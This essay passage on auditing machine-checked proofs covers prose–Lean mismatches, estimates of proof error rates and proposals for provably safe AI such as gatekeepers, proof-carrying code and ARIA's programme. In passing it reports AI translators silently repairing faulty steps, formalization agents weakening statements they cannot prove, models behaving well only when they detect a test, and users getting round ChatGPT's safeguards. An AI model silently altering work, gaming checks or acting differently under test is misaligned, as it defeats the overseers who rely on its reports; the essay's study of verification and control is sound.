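Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a website applied Buzzard's questions to their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. For this small collection, a sceptical reader would have learned much more by comparing the site's statements with what the files proved than by running another checker.

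The formal proof can also differ from the prose proof even when their theorems match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked an OpenAI model to translate into Lean a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean had therefore checked a valid proof of the theorem, but not the argument the model was asked to translate.

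Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the prose and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code gives no assurance that the prose proof is right, though they don't say the proof is wrong. They also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than any computational problem. This limit matters less to someone checking one particular paper.

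Lean has still proved the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues agree, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts the blow-up result among formalized theorems. A flaw in the prose proof may not matter to someone who needs only the main theorem, but it does matter to someone who wants to use one of the lemmas or adapt the argument to a new protocol. Key sizes in cryptography can depend on a bound, so even a slightly weaker formal bound could have practical consequences.

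Automatic translation can also hide errors in paper proofs, because an AI system may repair a faulty step without reporting it unless asked to record every departure from the text.

### An audit list

Steps 2 to 4 are mostly mechanical and come early because a failure there can save an expert days of reading.

1. **Identify what you are checking.** Find out which version of the protocol, the code and the proof belong together, and whether that is the version you will use.
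2. **Build everything from scratch, in a sandbox.** Turn on every module that the normal build skips, and search for admitted steps, which Lean marks with `sorry`. Then make a lemma false on purpose. If the build still succeeds, nothing is checking that lemma.
3. **List the axioms behind the main theorem.** Lean can print them. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package site Reservoir, checks a proof against a theorem and a set of permitted axioms that the auditor fixes in advance. Treat any unusual axiom as a claim that needs its own justification.
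4. **Run an independent checker.** Use a current version, and find out whether its developers copied parts of the original kernel.
5. **Read the theorem and all its definitions.** Write down in plain words what they say before you look at the paper's version, and pay special attention to definitions taken from other projects. The authors can make this easier. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, in *VEIL*, published a separate document that sets out the formal statements of their largely AI-written proof for people to compare with the paper.
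6. **Try to satisfy the definitions with something useless.** If a protocol that sends the witness in the clear counts as zero-knowledge, the definition is wrong. Run the specification on small inputs and compare the results with the standard's. The instructions for an AI translator in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) list other tricks to look for, such as assumptions that nothing can meet, or a weaker corollary in place of the real claim.
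7. **Mark where the proof stops, and test there.** Send duplicate, partial and malformed messages, fill the disk, restart machines at bad moments, and run the software on every type of processor you intend to use.
8. **Compare the prose with the formal text wherever you rely on the prose.** Check the lemmas you want to reuse and every number that affects a security level.
9. **Repeat the mechanical steps after each update.** Changes to the code, the proof assistant or its libraries can break a proof or alter the axioms it uses.

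## Estimating how often a paper proof is wrong

The failures of OCB2, EPaxos and the 1989 analysis of Needham-Schroeder show that published reasoning can mislead experts for years, but an error rate can't be calculated from them. That would require also counting the proofs that survive a check, which hardly anyone does. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* contrasts mathematics with medicine and psychology, where large literatures measure how often results are wrong. It finds little beyond anecdotes for published proofs. There also seems to be no survey of cryptographic proofs that counts both the sound ones and those retracted or corrected. The samples with a known total come from neighbouring fields.

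### Errors, false theorems and attacks

There are at least three ways to count wrong proofs. One can count all papers with an error (even a misprint), only papers in which a theorem is false as stated, or only protocols that somebody could attack. Dilithium's proof, for example, had a real gap that attackers could not exploit.

A protocol can have a valid proof and still be open to attack, so an attack does not always mean that a theorem is false. *Provably insecure group authentication* (Mitchell, 2021) examines a 2019 protocol and its 2013 predecessor, both published with security theorems. The protocols let the members of a group confirm that everyone named is taking part. In the older one, each member broadcasts a number, and everyone accepts if the numbers add up to a secret total.

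Suppose the total is 20. The attacker cuts one member off, lets some of the others complete a run and learns the total from their messages. The attacker then invites the victim to a run with people who are not there, waits for the victim's number, say 7, and sends numbers that add up to 13. The victim accepts. The 2013 proof tries to show only that nobody can forge another member's correct number, which this attacker never needs to do. The 2019 protocol multiplies instead of adding and has the same weakness. Its proof implicitly assumes attackers who only listen, so every step could be right and the attack would still work. (Mitchell had to correct a paper too. The first version misdescribed the 2019 protocol, and the attack changed with the correction.)

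### Nine papers, nine with mistakes

The best-known sample comes from research on programming languages. In *Run Your Research* (2012), Klein, Clements and colleagues took nine papers from the 2009 International Conference on Functional Programming and rewrote their definitions in Redex, a tool that runs such definitions and tests claims about them on random examples. They found mistakes in all nine, and the papers' authors confirmed them. (This is Casey Klein, not the Klein of the seL4 papers.)

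| Subject of the paper | Main problem | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that react to changing signals | A rule in a figure names the wrong construct | A copying error; the machine-checked original was right |
| Simplifying programs built from "arrows" | The procedure lacks steps and gets stuck on some inputs | False claim; repaired |
| Reusing saved results in concurrent programs | The safety theorem fails if the table of saved results has a wrong entry | False theorem, no verified repair; it seems to hold when the table starts empty, which is the important case |
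| A concurrency library for Haskell | A thread that should wait keeps running forever | No counterexample to the theorem, but the released library has the same fault |
| Translating web programs | Five errors in the translation and three in the languages it connects | False theorem despite a paper proof; no verified repair |
| Predicting which functions a program calls | Two analyses that should be equivalent give different answers | False theorem; repaired |
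| Continuations in Scala | The rules omit steps and apply an optimization where it is unsafe | The published description is wrong; according to its lead author, the Scala implementation does not make the optimization mistake |
| Automatic type conversions | Two mistakes in an example | Minor; most of the results had machine-checked proofs |
| Type inference | One rule restricts the wrong variables, another gives the wrong type, and a third is missing | False claim; repaired |

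All nine papers contained errors, and five contained a false theorem. But Klein and colleagues found no flaw that invalidated a paper's essential contribution. They repaired three of the five false claims, but did not find and verify a repair for the other two in the modest time they allowed.

Nine papers are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, finding false theorems in five of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 86%, and finding no ruined contributions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. The sample was not random, because the team chose papers that seemed suitable for Redex. Two of the papers already had machine-checked proofs. Those two had the copying error and the faulty example, and all five false theorems were in the other seven.

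Redex can find a counterexample, but it can't detect a gap in the proof of a true theorem, so the sample probably understates errors in arguments. The sample is a fairly good guide to symbolic models and consensus protocols, whose definitions are also lists of rules in which it is easy to forget a case. It is a weaker guide to reductions, which involve probability bounds, and it can't be used to estimate the rate of usable attacks, because none of the sampled papers models an attacker.

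### Fifty theorems from a leading journal

Some printed theorems are false even in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. AI models then audited the translations and found seven papers in which the printed theorem was false because an assumption was missing. Nearly all the omissions are trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ but omits the condition that ℓ is at least 2. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then 0.

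The rate of theorems false as printed is therefore at least 14%, although nobody has reported one that is false in substance. By early October 2026, other teams had submitted complete Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements. Any false statement would be among the other ten, because it could not be proved, so the 40 proofs don't amount to a perfect record on 40 trials. The published arguments may also still contain gaps, since the Lean proofs need not follow them. The sample covers about a quarter of the 207 papers the journal published in the period, and it favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean.

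Forgetting to write ℓ ≥ 2 does no harm among mathematicians, but an attacker may look for exactly the case that everyone assumed would not arise, as Lowe's example of a dishonest insider shows. For protocols, the 14% is perhaps best read as a sign of how often excellent authors and referees leave an assumption unstated.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. In mid-November the Xena Project still counted three retractions.

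Three in 722 is 0.4%, but this is a lower bound because it counts only the fatal errors that people had found and acted on within a few weeks. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing reporting by The Verge, mentions revisions to more than a dozen other papers in the first two days. OpenAI warned that some results without a formalization "could have issues", according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

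None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code protected the others, because the three withdrawals involved only one error. The Xena Project puts the share of papers with Lean code at about 45%. If so, a single error placed at random would fall in a paper without code 55% of the time. Signal Desk reports that OpenAI counted 300 formalized main results among 719 manuscripts, or 42%, which barely changes that probability. The two figures may measure different things, since some of the Lean code proves only an intermediate result.

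OpenAI had also filtered the papers before anyone outside the company saw them. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and the release groups its results into 372 families. It is unclear how many failed proofs OpenAI discarded.

The sample is also a weak guide to security protocols because its papers address open problems that other people had mostly stated beforehand, which leaves an author little room to prove something irrelevant. A protocol's designer often writes both the theorem and the definition of security, and that freedom leads to statement errors.

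### A library with no bugs

The clearest null result concerns code. In *Ready, Set, Verify!* (2018), Breitner, Spector-Zabusky and colleagues translated large parts of `containers`, a standard Haskell library of data structures, into Coq (now Rocq) and verified them. They found no bugs in the code, which was mature, widely used and highly optimized.

This is evidence that verification doesn't always find errors, but it doesn't measure the same thing as Klein's nine papers. Programmers had run this library for years, and an ordinary user who gets a wrong answer may well report it. Part of the specification also came from the library's own test suite, which the code presumably already passed. Ordinary use of a security protocol doesn't expose attacks in this way, because an attack requires someone to deliberately misbehave. Needham-Schroeder would have worked for every honest pair of users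 throughout the seventeen years before the attack was found.

### Why the samples mislead in both directions

Published checks tend to overstate how often proofs are wrong, because a check that finds no error is less interesting to publish. Suppose 100 teams each mechanize a proof, and ten find a false theorem. If all ten publish, but only 30 of the other 90 do, then a quarter of the published checks report a false theorem, although the true rate is a tenth. Some collections contain only papers with known mistakes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for example, tests error-finding software on papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. Such a collection is suitable for testing software but can't show how common mistakes are.

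Other effects hide errors. Most importantly, errors go unnoticed in papers that nobody reads. People usually mechanize proofs that matter and have already survived scrutiny. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) covers three papers by its own developers, and authors who volunteer their own work may be more careful than most. A team may repair a lemma without mentioning it, or get stuck and give up without learning whether the theorem was false. Lists of broken protocols omit flawed proofs of sound algorithms, such as the clock synchronization proof.

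AI checkers avoid some of this by reading everything, but they count suspected errors rather than confirmed ones. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran one on over 65,000 mathematics papers and reports error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview, with 6.1% in category theory. If the checker wrongly flagged just 4% of sound papers, nearly two thirds of the category theory papers it flagged would be false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applies a similar checker to papers from leading AI venues, but it counts mistakes of many kinds, so its figures don't measure how often theorems are false.

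The famous failures of widely used protocols probably exaggerate the rate of usable attacks, because many people want to find one. The lack of a known attack on an obscure protocol like Mitchell's is almost no evidence that it is secure, since few people are likely to have looked.

### A calculation with illustrative inputs

None of these samples gives the number a protocol's user wants, but a simple model shows what that number depends on. The model's inputs are illustrative rather than measured.

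Suppose that 1,000 claims that a protocol is secure each have a paper proof, and that 6% fail through an argument error and 4% through a statement error, with no claim failing both ways. If reviewers catch half of each kind and never reject a sound claim, they remove 30 claims with argument errors and 20 with statement errors. Of the 950 claims left, 50 are false, or 5.3%. A machine check that catches 95% of the remaining argument errors and no statement errors would leave, on average, 1.5 claims with argument errors and all 20 with statement errors, so 21.5 of 921.5 claims would be false, or 2.3%.

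In general, if *a* and *s* are the original shares of the two kinds of error, and *a*′ and *s*′ the shares that get past every check, the proportion of surviving claims that are false is

(*a*′ + *s*′) / (1 − *a* − *s* + *a*′ + *s*′).

The table changes the inputs one line at a time.

| Change | False claims without a machine check | With a machine check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Argument errors 12% instead of 6% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
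| Statement errors 8% instead of 4% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Argument errors 4% and statement errors 6% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of argument errors | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of statement errors | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| The machine check catches 80% of argument errors | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| The machine check catches every argument error | 5.3% | 2.2% |

Before a machine check, both kinds of error matter. Afterwards, statement errors account for over nine tenths of what is left, so the remaining error rate depends mostly on how common they are and how well reviewers catch them. A perfect machine check would barely lower that rate, but it would fall by more than half if reviewers caught 80% of statement errors instead of half. This may be realistic, since reviewers who no longer have to check the argument can spend the time on the theorem. The fourth line is probably closer to the situation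 for a protocol like TLS, where the best-known surprises came from what the theorems left out.

The model leaves out a complication. A machine check can itself introduce statement errors, because someone has to translate the theorem. Browning and colleagues found mistakes in 11 of their own 50 formal statements, after experts had already reviewed them. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had AI agents formalize 20 papers on mathematical optimization. Lean accepted all 20 projects, but experts then judged 21 of 494 statements unfaithful to the source. (The figures for the individual papers add up to 24 of 497.)

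Having about 4% bad translations would hardly affect the calculation if they were scattered at random, but they may not be. When an agent repeatedly failed to prove a statement, the system could add an assumption to it. In one unacceptable translation, the revised statement assumed key facts that the proof should have derived. Translations may therefore be wrong most often where the original argument is wrong. If half of all argument errors escaped the machine check this way, 3.8% of surviving claims would be false instead of 2.3%. This is another reason to compare the formal statement with the paper's.

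### Adjusting the estimate for a particular proof

A proof's age should lower the estimate only to the extent that people have kept checking it for errors. If readers found a tenth of the remaining errors each year, 23% would still be there after fourteen years, which is how long OCB2 lasted. The evidence is poor because the known long-lived errors are not a representative sample. Rivin reports errors in seven papers by Euler among 403 in one category. To estimate from this how often old papers are wrong, one would have to divide seven by the number of Euler's papers in the sample, not by 403.

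The number of readers is a better guide, provided they check the proof rather than just cite it. Widely read theorems in pure mathematics have held up well under machine checking. Besides the 40 from the *Annals*, Scientific American reports that an AI system from Math, Inc. formalized Viazovska's well-known result on packing spheres in 24 dimensions from the paper alone, in about 120,000 lines of Lean. These results are fairly good evidence that such theorems are true, and weaker evidence that their printed proofs have no gaps. The evidence applies less to protocols, as the much-cited EPaxos shows.

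The longer a proof is, the higher the estimate should be. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a proof of 100 steps would have a 10% chance of containing an error, and a proof of 1,000 steps a 63% chance. Real steps are not equally likely to be wrong, nor are their errors independent, and there is little direct evidence on the effect of length. In the sample by Bai and colleagues, an AI system's translations were unfaithful for 16 of 128 statements in the four papers of 29 pages or more, and for 8 of 369 in the sixteen shorter papers. These are the AI system's errors rather than the authors', but translating a proof and writing one both involve keeping track of many assumptions over many pages.

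The evidence that new techniques make a proof less reliable is mostly expert judgement. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), which argues that mathematicians should formalize results they obtain with AI, holds that a formalized proof is much more likely to be correct than a complicated, lengthy and novel informal argument. This is plausible, since readers of a new technique haven't yet learned where it tends to fail. But a familiar technique is risky too, because people stop checking it, as they did with the faulty step in Dilithium's proof. A reader should therefore raise the estimated chance of error for a new technique, and lower it for a familiar one only after finding a complete proof of the standard step and checking that its conditions hold.

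## What proposals for guaranteed safe AI ask a proof to establish

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would require developers of powerful AI systems to prove that their systems are safe, or to prove a limit on the risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out the general framework. It argues that tests alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers can miss failures and an AI system might behave well only when it detects a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

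A theorem about an AI system may have to cover the system's effects on the world, so it is much harder to state correctly than a theorem about the messages a few parties exchange in TLS.

### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either always or with at most some stated probability of failure.

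One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would relate sequences to disease, and its specification would rule out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. For each order, the system would have to verify that the risk stays below a set limit.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

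| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive ones | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
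| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks on the system; 8: testing with a known limit on what remains untested; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But the three grades are independent, so "proved safe" could describe a rigorous level 9 proof about a level 1 world model, which is a simulator nobody understands. Judging such a claim therefore requires all three grades.

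Dalrymple and colleagues keep the world model separate from the AI because the world model may be much simpler. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page. A program that plays chess well can be very hard to understand, but one can still use the rules to check that each of its moves is legal.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) focuses more on code and hardware. It proposes that powerful AI run as proof-carrying code, software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would run nothing else. "Provable contracts", rules built into secure hardware, would control machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers in the same way, and further contracts would govern changes to the rules.

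One example is a terrorist group that tries to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would reject the virus unless there was a proof that it was harmless, the chips would not run uncertified AI, the synthesizer would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off. The group would have to get past all of these barriers.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and then AI tools would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not reduce performance, since networks' success comes from how well they learn rather than how well they run. In their proposal, AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

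Some skills may be hard to write down as algorithms. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to that of a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognize her mother.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI, and base part of their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

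If someone has described a finite machine exactly, one could in principle check every state and find either a violation of a safety property or a proof that it holds, without appealing to Gödel. But 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a safety property can have a proof that nobody will ever find. The argument also applies only to the machine as described. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

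### Five things a proof could be about

The two papers overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build the AI and allow proofs about either the system or its outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro would also accept an AI that nobody understands if it proves that each action it recommends is safe. Between them, the proposals allow for proofs about quite different things:

| Subject of the proof | What it might establish | What it would leave open |
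|---|---|---|
| The network | Small changes to an image never change the answer | Larger changes, and properties that nobody can write as a formula |
| One output | This plan keeps the power grid stable in the world model | Whether the real grid behaves like the model |
| Code that replaces the network | The steering program meets its specification for every input | Skills that nobody can turn into code |
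| Software around the network | The AI can send data only through an approved channel | Harm done through that channel |
| Hardware | The chip runs only code with a valid proof | Physical tampering outside the model, and other chips |

### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple directed it at first. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

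In November 2025 the agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning track. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so they would soon have many of the abilities the track was meant to develop. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

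Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. A funding call with a deadline of 1 July 2026 asked for some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says the programme changed because AI progress had been faster than expected and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that would let many AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. It now aims to verify what AI systems produce, starting with software, and is due to end in 2027.

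The programme gave up much of its original ambition, though not because the original kind of proof had failed. A verified firewall can protect a water system from an AI-assisted attack, but its proof does not cover what the attacking AI will do elsewhere. The new goal has a better precedent. In HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

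The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. In it, Song and colleagues listed proofs and quantitative risk bounds as a promising research area, but judged that the models and methods of the time could not provide strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI worked on the document. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio helped to plan it, and Dalrymple contributed to it.

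AI has since become much better at proofs about code, as the work on ChaCha20-Poly1305 and Signal's library shows. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 forecast that AI would soon transform automated proof. The progress does not overturn the Singapore judgement, which was about how the AI systems themselves behave.

### Modelling the physical world

Critics object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the world accurate enough for the proposed guarantees. They often use DNA screening as an example. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such a guarantee would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity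 also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

One reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof requires only a model of the machine, not of any biology. Such a proof looks feasible and would be useful, but it doesn't cover a pathogen missing from the list. It also may not stop a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers. Song and colleagues warn more generally that people can split some harmful tasks into individually harmless steps.

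Another reply is to put the uncertainty into the model. The model of a self-driving car can allow a set of pedestrian movements instead of predicting one, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for all of them. The set is hard to choose. If it includes every physically possible movement, the car may never be able to pass a pedestrian, but if it leaves out a sudden jump into the road, the theorem doesn't cover that case.

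A proof can also take account of the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the real system should then meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a controller makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 96.5% for an hour (36,000 steps) but only about 42% for a day. This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. But 24 one-hour approvals give the same 42% for the day unless the checks in between can reveal that the model has gone wrong. They therefore also want monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that can take over.

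A proof can't supply the value of ε in the formula, so somebody has to estimate it from data or judgement. If the true value is ten times higher than the estimate, the guarantee for an hour falls to about 70%. The result is still a quantitative safety argument, but the estimate limits how strong it can be.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. One is that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is not entirely convincing, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate for only one plan, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan the specification is supposed to exclude. An AI's own knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

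They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The model is therefore worth writing down even when it is too weak for a guarantee, because outsiders can then challenge it.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

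Whether an action is safe also depends on context. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs care. People also disagree about how AI systems should behave. Song and colleagues call this disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, but they see voting and similar methods as ways to manage it.

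Developers can replace harm with something easier to measure, but a capable AI may then satisfy the measure and still do harm. Learning the specification from human choices has a similar weakness, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. If the formal specification instead defines "harmful" using a neural network that classifies outcomes, the theorem is about the outcomes the network classifies as harmful.

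Supporters answer that many useful specifications don't mention harm. For a self-driving car, nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but a specification can require that the car as a whole not hit anyone. Tegmark and Omohundro also say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is easier than specifying harm, but the TLS proofs that missed the Selfie attack suggest that "quite easy" is too optimistic.

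Another reply is that AI can help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. But people still have to decide which one is right. Ammann writes that, as proof search scales up, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme therefore also funds research on how people can review these and whose preferences the specifications should reflect.

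### Networks too large to verify

Researchers can prove some things about a network *f* directly. A typical theorem says that, for a given image *x*,

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*,

so that no small change to the image can alter the answer. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. With *N* such units there are up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive units, and the verifier may have to consider a great many of them. Shortcuts help, but Alur and colleagues report that formal verification still has serious problems of scale.

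Alur and colleagues add that verifiers often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no formula. For example, the theorem about images covers tiny changes to each pixel, but rain and fog matter more for a car and change an image in ways that are harder to describe.

Most supporters respond by proving properties of what the AI produces rather than of the AI itself. If an AI writes a program, a proof assistant can check the program however large the AI is. The same is true of a delivery schedule, as long as the limits on the schedule are precise. Statistical methods can handle uncertainty more naturally than exact proofs, but Alur and colleagues note that these methods give only probabilistic guarantees.

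ARIA's programme is interested in certificates for controllers, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a controller keeps an error *x* small, and the error's next value is *x*/2 + *w*, where the disturbance *w* is between −1 and 1. If |*x*| is at most 2, the next value is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 in size, so an error that starts in that range never leaves it. This property is called an invariant, and it serves as the certificate. For a complicated machine, an AI could learn an invariant, and a verifier would check that no single step breaks it. The check has to cover the controller's behaviour in every permitted state, so this method suits small control networks much better than chatbots.

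Developers can also verify the software that contains an AI. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among ways to improve AI security. This verification aims to prevent specific actions, such as sending data out without permission. That goal is far more modest than proving that an AI is safe, but people can already state the property precisely.

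Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but says this doesn't replace work on the safety of AI itself. He also doubts that developers could compete if they built only tools for this purpose instead of generally capable AI. A developer can avoid this problem by using proofs only for outputs that have a precise specification, but the AI's other outputs then have no guarantee.

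### The incompleteness result of 2026

Some critics go further and argue that complete verification is mathematically impossible. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) offers a proof. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a program that prints a million random digits almost certainly has to list them, which makes their complexity high.

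Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string *x*. The theorem says that, for any sound formal system and any large enough *n*, the system can't prove a statement of the form

"*x* complies with the policy, and *K*(*x*) > *n*".

Suppose the system could prove such a statement. A short program could then go through the system's proofs in order until it found a proof of one, and print the *x* it mentions. The program needs to contain only the rules of the system and the number *n*, so its length is at most a constant plus a small multiple of log *n*, which is less than *n* for large *n*. But the program prints *x*, so *K*(*x*) is also less than *n*, which contradicts the statement that the system proved.

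The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove *K*(*x*) > *n* for large *n*, and adding another claim to an unprovable statement doesn't make it provable. Hasan concludes from the theorem that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only that *x* complies, not how complex *x* is.

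A simple policy shows the error. Suppose a binary string complies if it begins with 0. Half of all strings comply, which meets Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are common, and some of these strings are arbitrarily complex. A verifier can still certify every one by reading its first digit. More realistic policies can work the same way. A verifier can check that a car's planned stopping distance is shorter than the gap ahead by comparing two numbers, however complicated the rest of the scene is.

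Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. But by Hasan's definition, a verifier certifies a case when a proof of compliance exists in its formal system. If Hasan's conclusion were right, it would also limit these attached proofs.

Some limits of this kind are real. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A paper by Alfonseca and others used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, observes that many popular summaries presented this argument as ruling out complex AI systems without unintended consequences.

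But developers don't have to decide every case. A program that counts down from ten to zero clearly stops, even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program does. Developers can write software with its proof in mind, and a gatekeeper can reject any system that lacks a valid proof. Rejecting some safe systems makes the gatekeeper less useful, but it doesn't compromise safety. These theorems don't settle whether anyone can build highly capable AI systems that pass such a check.

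## Judging a proof offered as evidence that an AI system is safe

If a developer gave a regulator a proof that an AI system is safe, the regulator would have to look for problems in the same four places as with a protocol: the statement, the argument, the step to running code, and the checker with the rest of the trusted base. But the record of protocol proofs is a better guide to some of these than to others.

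Proofs about AI systems would also contain argument errors, because they would have at least as many tedious cases as a proof about Raft. These errors are the easiest to deal with, because a machine check would remove nearly all of them. The developer would need a machine-checked proof anyway, since hardly anyone could read such a proof on paper.

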